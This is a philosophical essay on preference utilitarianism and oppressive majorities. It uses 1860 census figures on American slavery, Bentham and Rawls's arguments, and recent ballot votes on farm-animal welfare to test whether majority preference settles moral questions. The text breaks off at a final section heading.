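# Does majority preference settle moral questions? Preference-based ethics and the problem of oppressive majorities

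## What preference-based ethics counts, and how it adds preferences up

Preference-based ethics is a family of moral theories in which right and wrong depend on how far people, and perhaps other beings with wants, get what they prefer. The best known is preference utilitarianism. Preference utilitarians judge an act by working out how far it moves each person it affects toward or away from what they want, weighting each change by how much it matters to that person, and adding up the results. The right act is the one with the largest total.

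Preference-based ethics seems democratic because it gives no one's preferences extra weight on account of who they are. A persistent objection is that if preferences are all that matter morally, a group that is large enough or has strong enough preferences would seem able to make it right to oppress a group that is smaller or has weaker ones. Whether that follows depends on which preferences the theory counts and how it adds them up.

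The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams, editors of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), split utilitarianism into three claims. Consequentialism is the view that one should choose actions by the states of affairs they bring about. Welfarism is the view that only welfare, satisfaction or getting what one prefers makes one state of affairs better than another. Sum-ranking is the view that one compares states of affairs by adding up each person's welfare. One can give up any of these claims and keep the other two, as several attempts to repair the theory do.

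### Preferences instead of pleasure

Jeremy Bentham and the utilitarians of the nineteenth century added up pleasure and subtracted pain, a view known as hedonism. Preference utilitarians count satisfied preferences instead. The two views usually give similar results, since people mostly want what they expect to enjoy, but they can differ when someone wants something other than pleasure. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006), the essayist Brian Tomasik gives the examples of a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling and a person who refuses to enter a machine that would supply blissful experiences. If the fast brings the monk more misery than joy, a hedonist has to count it as a loss, while a preference utilitarian can count it as a success because the monk is getting what he wants.

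The economist John Harsanyi defended the preference view in an essay that Sen and Williams included in their collection. He thought hedonism rested on outdated psychology. Someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants the friend to be pleased, and the giver's own warm feeling is at most a side benefit. Someone who wants to solve a problem or win a game may well want the solution or the win itself, rather than the pleasure it brings.

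His deeper reason was a principle he called preference autonomy. In deciding what is good or bad for an individual, Harsanyi wrote, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". He counted only what he called true preferences, the ones a person would have with full information and careful thought, and he excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice.

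Some utilitarians still prefer happiness. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued for it in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism* (1990), partly because people care about one another. Suppose a citizen votes for a party that will make her poorer, because she believes most people will do better under it. Her preference already has other people's welfare folded into it. Ng writes such a preference as the person's own welfare plus some fraction of everyone else's:

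u = w + a × (sum of everyone else's welfare), with a between 0 and 1.

If a total counts everyone's welfare directly and again through one person's concern for it, it counts the same welfare more than once. Ng's example involves benevolent concern, but ill will toward others enters a total of unfiltered preferences in the same way, and that matters much more for the complaint about oppression. Peter Singer, for decades the most prominent preference utilitarian, also switched to the older view, hedonistic utilitarianism. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) answered critics of their case for it.

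### Measuring how strong a preference is

A person who gets a good job but no bicycle has satisfied the same number of desires as a person who gets the bicycle but no job. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, use this case to show that a plausible theory can't just count satisfied desires but has to consider how strong the desires are.

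Harsanyi measured the strength of a preference by the risk a person would take to satisfy it. Suppose someone pays $5 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000. The prize is only 200 times the price, but at those odds the purchase makes sense only if winning matters to the buyer at least 1,000 times as much as the $5. Perhaps the buyer badly needs a deposit for a car. Harsanyi also gave the example of a person who risks death to escape a despotic government that had barred him from higher education. Taking that risk is good evidence of how much he wants to go to university, and Harsanyi saw nothing wrong with giving such a desire high social priority.

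The utility numbers this procedure produces are named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who set out the underlying theory in 1944. John Weymark's encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)* (2013) describes a dispute over whether these numbers measure what a moral theory needs. Sen argued in 1976 that they are the wrong kind of numbers for comparing welfare, and Weymark later formalized the argument. For example, suppose three outcomes really matter to a cautious person to the degree 0, 25 and 100, but she treats gambles as if the values were the square roots, 0, 5 and 10. She will be indifferent between the middle outcome for certain and a coin toss between the best and the worst. Harsanyi's method then puts the middle outcome halfway up her scale, when it is really a quarter of the way up.

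Harsanyi answered that people's willingness to gamble is explained by how much importance they attach to what they might win or lose, so the numbers measure more than a taste for gambling. That seems right for the buyer who needs a car. It is less convincing for two people who want an education equally and differ only in their willingness to take risks. If a society punished boldness in one group, members of that group would learn to take fewer risks, and they would then appear to want things less.

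Risk also gave Harsanyi his argument for adding. Imagine choosing between two societies without knowing which position you will hold, with an equal chance of each. A rational chooser, he argued, picks the society with the higher expected utility, which with n people is

W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n.

This is the average of everyone's utility, and as long as the number of people stays fixed, it ranks options just as the sum does. His second argument for this ranking assumes that each person's preferences are rational under risk, that the moral judge's are too, and that the judge prefers A to B whenever somebody does and nobody prefers B to A (a version of the Pareto principle). It follows mathematically that the judge must rank societies by a weighted sum of individual utilities, and equal treatment then makes the weights equal. John Rawls started from a very similar imaginary choice but reached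 a quite different conclusion, because he rejected the use of probabilities and had the chooser compare societies by the worst position in each.

### Comparing one person with another

Adding preferences across people assumes a common unit of strength. Each person's behaviour, taken separately, does not seem to support interpersonal comparisons, which are judgements that one person's preference is stronger than another's. A person's choices between gambles reveal the relative strengths of their own preferences, but not the size of their scale compared with anyone else's. Choosing that size is therefore a moral question in its own right when some beings might have enormously strong preferences.

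Greaves and Lederman illustrate the difficulty of comparing utilities between people with Emily and Faruk, who each rank possible states of the world. Nothing obvious connects their two rankings, whereas a hedonist might at least look for similar brain states. Yet some comparisons are surely true. For example, someone who gives five dollars to a malaria charity loses far less than a child can expect to gain from a mosquito net. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded modern social choice theory, held that comparing utilities between people has no meaning at all, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

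Harsanyi thought people make these comparisons all the time and can hardly avoid it. For example, a family with one nut left has to decide who needs it most. To decide, we imagine being in another person's position, with that person's tastes and upbringing. Someone who hates fish should not judge a fish lover's enjoyment of dinner by their own distaste. Harsanyi assumed that people react in much the same way once we allow for such differences. Nobody can test that assumption directly, but he pointed out that the same is true of the assumption that other people have feelings, and that it would be odd to accept one and reject the other.

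A more elaborate version of his idea relies on "extended preferences", such as a preference for being Makena and eating meat over being Laurence and eating fish. If everyone had the same extended preferences, they would provide a common scale. Greaves and Lederman accept that such preferences make sense but think they cannot solve the problem, because a theory built on them will either override people's preferences about their own lives, leave a huge number of comparisons unsettled, or accept some very odd claims about how preferences make a life go well.

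Perhaps we can't reasonably deny that some rough comparisons of the strength of different people's preferences are possible, but precise ones are difficult to justify. That counts in favour of majority rule, which requires only information about which option each person prefers, not how strongly they prefer it.

### Three meanings of "the majority prefers it"

People who say "the majority prefers it" may mean that more people prefer it than oppose it, which is the headcount majority rule uses. They may mean that the weighted total of preferences favours it, which is what matters to a preference utilitarian. Or they may mean that most people believe it is right.

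That last meaning is easily confused with the others. Harsanyi distinguished a person's personal preferences, which guide everyday life and favour family and friends, from moral preferences, which give equal weight to everyone's interests. He adds up the personal preferences, and treats a moral preference as someone's estimate of the total. So if 90 people in 100 believe that a policy is right, their belief adds nothing to the case for it, and they may have misjudged how the policy affects the other ten.

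Tomasik, by contrast, counts moral convictions along with all other preferences. He imagines a universe with two inhabitants. Chris believes he has a duty to build domino towers, and Dorothy's only goal is to prevent them. If Dorothy holds her belief twice as strongly, Tomasik gives it twice the consideration, so the towers should not be built. The drawback is that fanatics then count for more than people with doubts.

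Counting the people who prefer an option and adding up everyone's gains and losses can give different answers, in either direction. Suppose a society has 100 people whose gains and losses can all be measured on one scale, which is a generous assumption.

| Proposal | Total | Majority rule | Preference utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people gain 1 each, 40 lose 3 each | 60 − 120 = −60 | Accept | Reject |
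| 95 people gain 1 each, 5 lose 10 each | 95 − 50 = +45 | Accept | Accept |
| 10 people gain 20 each, 90 lose 2 each | 200 − 180 = +20 | Reject | Accept |

If 60 people each gain a little and 40 each lose three times as much, the minority's preferences prevail under preference utilitarianism. So it is a mistake to object that the theory is just majority rule. The 40 are protected because their individual losses are large enough, and there are enough of them, to outweigh the majority's gains.

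The objection has to take one of two other forms. The first is that the larger group wins because of its numbers. If five people lose ten units each so that 95 others can gain one each, the proposal passes under the theory. The total favours the five only if each of them loses more than 19. With one victim and 99 beneficiaries, the victim would have to lose more than 99. In general, if m people gain g each and the other 100 − m lose l each, the proposal passes whenever m × g is greater than (100 − m) × l. So the smaller the minority, the more each member must lose before the total turns in their favour.

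In the other form, the strongest preferences win. Ten people who each gain 20 can impose a loss on 90 others, whom a majority vote would protect. This matters for oppression too, since a small ruling class may care a great deal about its privileges.

A utilitarian can defend the proposal with five victims using Harsanyi's equal-chance test. On that test, the proposal amounts to a 95% chance of gaining 1 and a 5% chance of losing 10, which is worth +0.45 on average. A rational person would accept, because the units already reflect the risks people would take. According to Ng, the proposal still feels wrong because people rightly think that a dollar matters more to the poor than to the rich, and then apply the same discount to utility, which already accounts for that difference.

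But nobody in the example is offered a gamble. Five particular people lose, and other people gain. Sen and Williams complained that in such a sum, persons matter no more than individual petrol tanks do in an analysis of national petrol consumption. Much of the disagreement between utilitarians and their critics is over whether this complaint is decisive, and more careful measurement will not settle it.

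### From an unopposed majority to the sum

In *An Argument for Utilitarianism*, Ng and Singer (1981) tried to derive the utilitarian sum from a premise about majorities. They hoped to persuade people who did not already consider themselves utilitarians. Their premise, Weak Majority Preference, is that if at least half of a community prefers X to Y, and nobody prefers Y to X, then X is better for the community. This is much weaker than majority rule because it doesn't apply if even one person prefers Y.

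Ng and Singer combined it with the fact that people can't perceive very small differences. Someone may be unable to tell coffee with 2 spoons of sugar from coffee with 1.9, or 1.9 from 1.8, and yet be able to tell 2 from 1.8. Ng and Singer used the smallest difference a person can notice as the unit of utility.

Here is how the argument runs with four people, Ann, Bob, Cal and Dee.

1. Raise Ann and Bob by the largest amount they cannot notice, and lower Cal and Dee by the largest amount they cannot notice. If Ann and Bob gained a shade more, they would prefer the change and nobody would oppose it, so it would be an improvement. If Cal and Dee lost a shade more, it would be a change for the worse by the same reasoning. Assuming that social welfare does not jump, the change must leave it exactly where it was.
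2. Now raise Ann and Cal by that amount and lower Bob and Dee. Again social welfare stays the same.
3. Put the two changes together. Bob and Cal are back where they began, Ann is up two units and Dee is down two.

So moving two units from Dee to Ann makes no difference to social welfare. Since the same argument applies to any two people, a unit is worth the same whoever has it, and social welfare is the sum of everyone's units. If the proof works, it also establishes a common unit. The proof starts from a premise about what an unopposed majority wants, yet it leads to a rule that will overrule a majority of 60 when the other 40 have more to lose in total.

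Replying in *Ng and Singer on Utilitarianism* (1983), David Gordon granted that the premise sounds acceptable but rejected the derivation. Ng and Singer (1983), in a reply under the same title, stated their two further assumptions: social welfare must not jump when someone's utility changes by a tiny amount, and it must be possible to rank any two states consistently. Neither assumption is utilitarian by itself, so they had a fair answer to the charge of assuming their conclusion. The proof also looks suspicious because it chains indifferences together but starts from people whose indifferences do not chain. Ng and Singer (1990), in *An argument for utilitarianism*, defended this step by arguing that the social indifferences are exact, while the individual ones are only failures to notice a difference.

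Other economists have challenged the premise. *The utilitarian criterion, finite sensibility, and the weak majority preference principle*, a further study of Ng's model, shows that the sum is the only possible result for just a few very special choices of moral premise. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, object that a principle that starts by counting people seems to have addition built in. They also point out that it permits society to take something from a person as long as the person does not notice, which they think smacks of deception. With only two people, for example, the principle approves of moving one cent from a person who will not miss it to one who will feel the benefit.

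Ng answered that his critics' own theory ends up approving the same transfer. He is right, but that does not make the premise, Weak Majority Preference, any more acceptable. The proof needs cases where half the community gains and the other half loses a little without noticing. The premise sounds harmless because one pictures the other half losing nothing. Someone who doubts that a barely noticeable gain for one person outweighs any unnoticed loss to another has no reason to grant the premise in the cases the proof needs.

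Argenziano and Gilboa reach a similar sum from a different premise, which they call Consistency. It holds that if only one person's goods change, society should rank the outcomes as that person does, and be indifferent when that person is. Ng finds both premises compelling under the usual simplifications. But Alexandrie (2023), in *Two impossibility results for social choice under individual indifference intransitivity*, proved that no reasonably coherent social ranking can satisfy both premises when people can be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but not between A and C.

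Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge another oddity in the unit. Suppose there are two bottles of wine to share out, one exquisite and one ordinary. A connoisseur notices many differences between the wines and a novice hardly any, so the connoisseur gets the good bottle, perhaps thanks to a palate trained at great expense. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest counting the pleasure the novice could learn to take in good wine. That may well change who gets the bottle, but whoever can notice finer differences still has the larger claim, so the method again favors the strongest.

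### Kinds of repair

Some oppressive majorities are majorities only because the count leaves out their victims. The remedy is to widen the moral circle, the set of beings whose preferences or interests count. If the problem is hatred or contempt, a preference filter removes certain preferences before the rest are added up. Another option is to change how preferences are added, for instance by putting everyone's on a scale of the same length. A rights constraint limits what may be done to an individual, even when crossing that limit would raise the total. Reflective correction replaces people's actual preferences with the ones they would have if they were informed and thinking clearly.

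## Slavery in the American South: a majority that was not counted

Elected legislatures kept slavery legal in the American South, even in South Carolina and Mississippi, where enslaved people made up more than half of the population in 1860. If the right policy for those states was whatever most of their people preferred, slavery was almost certainly the wrong one. Slavery looks more like a majority oppressing a minority in the country as a whole, where about one person in eight was enslaved.

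### The 1860 figures

Census officials tabulated the free and enslaved populations of every county, as the U.S. Census Bureau's *1860 Census* page explains. The state figures below come from Civil War in the East's *State Populations in 1860*, and the national figures from NCpedia's *Population of the United States, 1790-1860*.

| Place | Total population | Free | Enslaved | Enslaved share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
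| South Carolina | 703,708 | 301,302 | 402,406 | 57.2% |
| Mississippi | 791,305 | 354,674 | 436,631 | 55.2% |
| United States | 31,443,321 | 27,489,561 | 3,953,760 | 12.6% |

South Carolina was the first state to leave the Union, and Mississippi was the second. *Mapping Slavery* (2012) describes an 1861 map with a table ranking states by enslaved population, and the ranking closely matched the order in which the states seceded. South Carolina's secession convention acted in the name of the people of the state, but most of those people were enslaved and had no say in choosing its delegates.

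The Constitution partly counted enslaved people when it allotted seats in the House of Representatives. Each state's share depended on its free population plus three-fifths of its enslaved population. On the 1860 figures, this rule raised the population used to allot South Carolina's seats from 301,302 to about 542,700, an increase of 80%. Only free men voted for the representatives who filled the extra seats. Enslaved people therefore increased their state's political power, but their preferences had no influence on how its representatives used that power.

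### If every adult had voted

Suppose that every adult in 1860 had voted, without threats, on whether to keep slavery, and that all the enslaved voted to end it and all the free voted to keep it. Many free people opposed slavery, so this deliberately overstates support for keeping it.

The calculation also assumes that enslaved people made up about the same share of adults as of the whole population. Census counts posted on Authentic Campaigner, a Civil War forum, suggest that they did. Among males aged 10 to 50, 59% were enslaved in South Carolina and 56% in Mississippi. These figures include boys as well as men, but they make it unlikely that the enslaved majority consisted mostly of children.

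On these assumptions, slavery would have lost by 57 to 43 in South Carolina and by 55 to 45 in Mississippi. The result would have been reversed only if more than one in eight enslaved voters in South Carolina, or about one in eleven in Mississippi, had voted for their own enslavement. The vote in Louisiana would have been very close. Enslaved people were 47% of its population, and free Black people, a few of whom owned slaves, were nearly another 3%. If all of them had voted for abolition, the support of about one white voter in a hundred could have given it a majority.

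On the same assumptions, a national vote would have kept slavery by 87 to 13. Abolition would have needed support from about 43% of free voters to win, and it probably would not have had that much. Even the Republican Party, which won the presidency that year, did not propose to end slavery in the states that already had it. The eleven states that formed the Confederacy would together have kept slavery too, since only 39% of their people were enslaved.

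The result of a majority vote depends on which population votes, and majority rule does not specify which population that should be. Defenders of slavery said that each state should decide on slavery for itself. In South Carolina, they would have lost a vote that included everyone in the state, but they might well have won a vote of the whole country.

Even if enslaved people had been able to vote, their share of a national vote would also have shrunk as slavery grew. According to NCpedia, there were 697,681 enslaved people in 1790, nearly 18% of the population. By 1860 their number had risen almost sixfold, but the free population had grown faster, so the enslaved share had fallen to less than 13%.

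### Adding up gains and losses

A preference utilitarian must consider how much each person gains or loses. As in the society of 100 people, slavery raises the total only if the number of beneficiaries times their average gain exceeds the number of enslaved people times their average loss. The result therefore depends on whether every free person benefited or only the slaveholders did. *1860 Census Population*, a table of families and slaveholders by state, lists 26,701 slaveholders in South Carolina and 393,975 in the whole country. If each slaveholder stands for one family, and a free family had a little over five members, the break-even points are as follows.

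| Who gains from slavery | South Carolina | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Every free person | 1.3 | 0.14 |
| Slaveholders and their families | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Slaveholders only | 15 | 10 |

Each number is the average beneficiary's gain, as a multiple of an enslaved person's loss, at which slavery's total gains would equal its total losses. In South Carolina the figure is above 1 on every assumption. Even if every free person in the state benefited, they would have to gain, on average, a third more than an enslaved person lost, which is very hard to believe. Most free people were not slaveholders, and those who were gained income and comfort, while enslaved people lost control over their work, their bodies and whether their families stayed together.

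Nationally, the result depends heavily on who is assumed to have benefited. If only slaveholding families gained, each member would still have to gain nearly twice what an enslaved person lost for total gains to match total losses. If every free person gained, an average gain of a seventh of that loss would be enough. A shopkeeper in Ohio may have gained a little from cheap cotton, while a free labourer may have lost by competing with people who worked without pay. Gains of that kind seem unlikely to average a seventh of what a person loses through lifelong enslavement.

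Harsanyi's equal-chance test leads to the same conclusion. A person placed at random in the United States of 1860 would have had a one in eight chance of being enslaved for life and a seven in eight chance of receiving whatever benefits slavery gave free people. Anyone who would refuse that gamble must think the loss is more than seven times as large as the average gain. Nobody has measured the loss or the gain, but I think few people who understood the gamble would accept it.

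A preference utilitarian who counted everyone could condemn slavery even where a national majority would have voted to keep it. In South Carolina and Mississippi, a majority would also have rejected it if everyone had been counted. Much of what critics blame on majority preference resulted from the decision to leave out most people's preferences.

However, counting people's preferences does not guarantee their freedom if they are a minority, because the smaller the minority, the larger each member's loss must be to outweigh everyone else's gains. A theory that counts everyone affected also has to count people abroad who bought cheap cotton. If there were as many beneficiaries abroad as there were free people in the United States, the national break-even point would fall from a seventh to a fourteenth. Widening the moral circle is the natural remedy when the victims are farm animals, but it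 brings in distant beneficiaries along with the victims. On R. M. Hare's imaginary island, discussed below, everyone counts and slavery still satisfies more preferences than freedom.

### Bentham's arithmetic

Utilitarians were making this kind of calculation long before 1860. In *Principles of the Civil Code*, Bentham defined slavery as a lifelong obligation to serve. He thought laws could do little to make it milder, because a master has endless ways to torment a slave who refuses him, and a slave who goes to court has to live with the master afterwards.

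Bentham's main argument starts from what people want. Masters must find slavery agreeable, since they could end it whenever they liked, and slaves must find it disagreeable, since only restraint keeps them in it. He granted that habit makes slavery less disagreeable, because someone who has never been free may miss freedom less than outsiders imagine. But he thought it pointless to speculate about how slaves ought to feel when their choices were so plain: "no one is a slave but he wishes to become free". Some people compared slavery with being a schoolboy for life, and many adults remember school as their happiest time. Bentham replied that schoolboys are happy because of their youth and company, and that none of them would agree to stay at school for ever.

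He wrote that if each master had only one slave, one might hesitate to judge, and the good might nearly equal the evil. But once established, he argued, slavery always "becomes the lot of the greatest number", because one master may own hundreds or thousands of people. It therefore harms many more people than it benefits.

Bentham also argued that slavery reduces production. A slave who works harder only shows the master how much more to demand, so slaves hide what they can do. They also have little reason to save or to invent better methods, since someone else can take whatever they gain. Free workers would therefore produce more than enough to cover the master's loss.

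Bentham was counting pleasure, but his calculation also works for preferences because he measured happiness largely by what people choose. He wrote that it is absurd to reason about people's happiness "otherwise than with a reference to their own desires and feelings". We can compare the strength of the master's preference for keeping slaves with the strength of the slave's preference for freedom, just as Bentham compared the master's pleasure with the slave's misery. The two comparisons could give different results if slaves stopped wanting freedom while still suffering without it, which is the problem of the contented slave.

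The American figures support Bentham only in part. There were about 10 enslaved people for each slaveholder in the country and 15 in South Carolina, so slavery did harm more people than it directly benefited. But enslaved people were a majority only in some places. Bentham's comparison leaves out everyone who was neither master nor slave, a group that made up most of the US population.

It also leaves out the master's family. According to *Selected Statistics on Slavery in the United States*, a university page based on the 1860 census, nearly half of the country's 385,000 slaveholders owned fewer than five people. On a farm with three slaves and a family of five, the people who benefited outnumbered the people who suffered. Bentham's reason for hesitating would then apply to nearly half of American slaveholdings, although these held at most about 770,000 of the nearly four million enslaved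 people.

I think Bentham conceded too much about one slave to one master. Hardly anyone would accept a coin toss between owning a slave and being one, and Bentham himself insisted that no free person is willing to become a slave. By Harsanyi's measure, refusing the coin toss means that a slave loses more than a master gains, so slavery lowers total utility even when there are as many masters as slaves. The argument against slavery is better when it rests on the size of the slave's loss, because it then applies to small farms as well as large plantations.

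### Rawls and the slaveholder's gains

In *Justice as Fairness*, John Rawls (1958) objected to weighing the master's gain against the slave's loss. He said it would be absurd to accuse the classical utilitarians of approving of slavery, but he criticised the reasons they could give for condemning it. A utilitarian can say that slavery is unjust because the slaveholder's advantages do not make up for the harm to the slave and the burden on society of an inefficient system of labour, which are essentially Bentham's two arguments. In Rawls's view, this reasoning is mistaken because it counts the slaveholder's advantages in slavery's favour.

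Rawls reached this conclusion by considering how people could settle complaints about their shared institutions. Each person proposes principles for judging complaints, knowing that everyone will later have to live by them in circumstances nobody can foresee, so nobody can tailor a principle to their own advantage. Rawls suggested that people would therefore be as careful as someone designing an institution in which an enemy will assign them their place.

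He thought they could agree on two principles:

1. Everyone has an equal right to the most extensive liberty compatible with a like liberty for all.
2. Inequalities are acceptable only if one can reasonably expect them to work out for everyone's advantage, and only if the positions that carry special benefits are open to all.

Unlike the utilitarians, Rawls requires that everyone benefit, so a large gain to one group cannot make up for a loss to another. Slavery fails this requirement and also violates the principle of equal liberty. Master and slave therefore could not both accept, as equals, the principle that gives the master his position.

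It follows, according to Rawls, that the master's gains from that position do not count. In *Justice as Fairness* he wrote that they "have no weight at all", so there is nothing for the slave's suffering to outweigh. This applies only to what someone gains as a slaveholder. As a person, the slaveholder also needs food and shelter, and nothing in Rawls's argument prevents us from counting those needs when we design a free society to replace slavery.

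Rawls quoted a passage from Bentham that shows most clearly how their views differ. Bentham held that even "the most abominable pleasure which the vilest of malefactors ever reaped" would not be bad if it stood alone. It deserves punishment because it always comes with far greater pain. For Bentham, then, a slaveholder's pleasure is good in itself but outweighed by the pain that comes with it, whereas Rawls denied that this pleasure is any reason at all for having slavery.

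Rawls also anticipated the utilitarian reply that rules of justice are useful generalizations. On this view, people do well to regard slavery as always unjust because it is nearly always less efficient than the alternatives. But if slavery ever did lead to the greatest satisfaction of desire, it would be right in that case, and the common belief that it is always wrong would be a useful error.

Rawls answered that slaveholders' gains never excuse slavery, even if they exceed the losses to slaves and society. He called the argument that they do a "moral fallacy", because the slaveholder, "by his own admission", has no moral title to those gains. He allowed that other facts might sometimes excuse slavery for a while, for example if a society had inherited it and needed to dismantle it piece by piece, or if it had replaced something worse.

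### Wrong answer or wrong reason?

Rawls's argument does not show that utilitarians give the wrong answer about slavery in the American South. By any believable estimate, the enslaved lost far more than others gained, and Rawls does not dispute this. To show that utilitarianism gives a wrong answer, he would need an actual case in which the gains were larger. He claims only that if there were such a case, a utilitarian would have to approve of slavery. Many utilitarians would agree, but add that no such case will ever arise.

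One objection to utilitarianism is that it condemns slavery on the wrong grounds. If two plantations treat their slaves in exactly the same way, but only one makes its owner rich, a utilitarian has to say that the profitable one is less bad because someone benefits from it. Yet it would be strange to tell the slaves there that the owner's wealth makes their situation less unjust. A utilitarian can fairly reply that each slave's loss is the same on both plantations, and that only the overall outcome is better on the profitable one. But this reply distinguishes how badly a person has been treated from how good the outcome is, and a theory that judges acts only by the total does not make that distinction.

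Utilitarians who agree with Rawls that slavery must end may still disagree with him about how soon and about who should pay, because their reasons for ending it differ. Bentham wanted emancipation to be gradual, partly because he feared that a violent upheaval would do enormous harm, but also because he wanted it to benefit the masters if possible. He suggested letting slaves buy their freedom at a price agreed with their owner, and freeing a tenth of an estate's slaves, chosen by lot, whenever the estate changed hands, since he thought an heir would hardly notice the difference. Ignoring births and deaths, the second rule alone would leave more than half of the slaves in slavery after six inheritances. Rawls could accept delay if it were needed to prevent disorder or starvation, but not to spare the heir a loss, and he could not agree that a master is owed a price for someone's freedom.

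The weakest step in Rawls's argument is the slaveholder's "admission". Many slaveholders in 1860 said openly that slavery was right, so Rawls has to mean that they would not accept its principle if they had to choose principles without knowing their own place in society. But Harsanyi's chooser, who has an equal chance of being anyone, is just as impartial and maximizes average utility. If Harsanyi is right, a slaveholder's gains are as legitimate as anyone else's until we have added up everyone's gains and losses. So Rawls can't rule out those gains without first showing that people in such a position would choose his principles over Harsanyi's. In the 1958 paper, he said his remarks were not a proof that they would.

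It is very plausible that a slaveholder's profits do nothing to justify slavery, even if one doubts Rawls's explanation of why. A utilitarian might agree and leave such gains out of the total. This would exclude many more preferences than Harsanyi does, since he removes only those with motives such as malice or envy. A planter who wants cheap labour and does not care about the people who supply it need not have any such motive. Harsanyi would therefore still count his preference for a larger profit, although preferences like it did a great deal to keep slavery going.

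To filter out the planter's preference, a utilitarian has to consider what the planter is claiming and whether he has a right to it. Rawls thought that taking this step would change the theory's "inspiration altogether". I think he was right, because anyone who applies the filter must know that slavery is unjust before adding up any preferences. In Sen and Williams's terms, the utilitarian has given up welfarism, since two equally strong preferences can now count differently depending on whether satisfying them would be just. Someone might reasonably prefer the revised theory, which still adds up preferences when people disagree about where to build a road or how to spend a budget. But under that theory slavery is wrong because it violates a principle of justice, whatever the census figures were.

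## Votes on farm animals: a majority deciding for those who cannot vote

Unlike South Carolina's enslaved majority, hens could not be given the vote under any rules. Any majority that decides how hens live therefore consists entirely of people, most of whom eat eggs. Since 2018, voters in several places have decided directly whether to restrict or end some kinds of animal farming or slaughter.

### Four votes

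| Place and date | Proposal | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, November 2018 | Minimum standards for housing hens, breeding pigs and veal calves | 62.7% | 37.3% |
| Switzerland, September 2022 | Ban on factory farming, with the same standards for imports | 37.1% | 62.9% |
| Sonoma County, California, November 2024 | Ban on large animal farms | 15.0% | 85.0% |
| Denver, Colorado, November 2024 | Ban on slaughterhouses | 35.7% | 64.3% |

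California's Proposition 12 required farmers to keep egg-laying hens out of cages after 2021. It also prohibited businesses from selling certain meat and eggs from animals kept in violation of the new standards, according to the ballot summary published by UC Law San Francisco (2018). The sales rule also affects farms in other states. The California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote* (2018) records 7,551,434 votes for the proposition and 4,499,702 against. Turnout was 64.5% of registered voters and 50.5% of eligible voters, so 30% of eligible Californians voted Yes.

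The Swiss initiative would have written the dignity of farm animals into the constitution and banned factory farming. All Swiss farms, and foreign farms that sold to Switzerland, would have had to meet at least the 2018 standards of Bio Suisse, the country's organic farming association. The Swiss government warned on its *Factory Farming Initiative* page that this would break trade agreements and raise food prices. SWI swissinfo.ch reported that farmers would have had up to 25 years to adapt. Turnout was 52.3%, and only one half-canton voted in favour, according to the Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *Popular votes*.

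Sonoma County's Measure J targeted concentrated animal feeding operations, the official American term for large farms that keep animals in confinement. According to Ballotpedia's *Sonoma County, California, Measure J, Concentrated Animal Feeding Operations Initiative (November 2024)*, it would have banned them outside the coastal zone, given existing ones three years to phase out, and set up retraining for their workers. Sonoma County's *Official Election Results* (2024) show that voters rejected it by 205,985 to 36,268, with 82% of registered voters taking part. Of the three votes in California and Switzerland, only this one had a winning side that made up a majority of everyone entitled to vote.

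Denver's Ordinance 309 would have banned slaughterhouses in the city and closed an employee-owned packing plant with 160 jobs by January 2026, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). Voters rejected it by 64.3% to 35.7%, according to a later count reported in the student newspaper The DU Clarion. A ban on fur products also failed that day, with 42.1% of voters in support.

Pork producers and their allies in Congress have tried to overturn Proposition 12. The US Supreme Court rejected one challenge in 2023 and declined to hear another in June 2025. The next month, the Justice Department sued California, arguing that federal law on egg inspection overrides the state's egg rules. Also in 2025, Representative Ashley Hinson introduced the Save Our Bacon Act, which would have stopped states from applying such standards to meat producers elsewhere. The House passed a farm bill with nearly identical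 wording in 2026 (campaign page, *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill*). The Senate Agriculture Committee left that wording out of its draft (Bridges 2026, *Senate Ag Committee Farm Bill Spares Animal Welfare Law, for Now*). In September the committee moved ahead with a bill that leaves state farm animal laws alone, according to Animal Wellness Action's *Senate Agriculture Committee Moves Ahead with Partisan Farm Bill* (2026). Humane World for Animals, another campaign group, has since announced the act's defeat in *Major victory*.

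### Two questions on one ballot

A Californian deciding how to vote on Proposition 12 might consider what she wants to pay for eggs or what people owe to hens. The ballot does not record which question she answered.

Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, distinguishes adding up people's interests from combining their moral views. Adding up interests requires knowing what each person would prefer for their own sake if they were rational and well informed. Combining moral views requires knowing what each person would prefer if they were rational, well informed and impartial. A voting rule instead takes each voter's ranking of the options whatever the motive behind it, which Adler thinks is proper for an institution that has to reach decisions.

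Suppose a new law would give hens more space but make eggs slightly more expensive for all 100 voters, 70 of whom believe people owe hens more space. The law fails 100 to 0 if everyone votes on price, and passes 70 to 30 if everyone votes on what people owe hens. If 25 of the 70 vote on price instead, it fails 55 to 45. Anyone who saw only that last result might wrongly conclude that most voters think hens have enough space.

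The county results for Proposition 12 suggest that some voters did consider their own livelihoods. In four large counties, the Democrat won between 49% and 50% of the vote for governor that day. In two of them, Orange and Riverside, which are mostly suburban, 59% and 58% voted for Proposition 12. In the other two, Fresno and Stanislaus, in the farming country of the Central Valley, only 48% did. Party loyalty can't explain a gap of about ten points between counties so evenly split. Self-interest is the obvious explanation, but people who live near farms may also have different beliefs about how the animals are treated, and the results don't show how much each mattered.

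A preference utilitarian who wants to use such a vote has a further problem if she counts only human beings, and only what they want for themselves. She then excludes both the hens' own preferences and the voters' concern for the hens. Only the price of eggs and the income of farmers remain, so her calculation favors keeping the cages, however miserable the hens are.

She could count the voters' concern after all, but then a hen's claim to more space would depend on how many people happened to care about hens. She would also have to decide whether to count people's disapproval of how others live, which is the issue in the segregated law school case. Or she could count the hens' own preferences, as the next section does. The election results show only what the human voters chose, so she can't use them to decide between these approaches.

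### If moral facts depended on moral preferences

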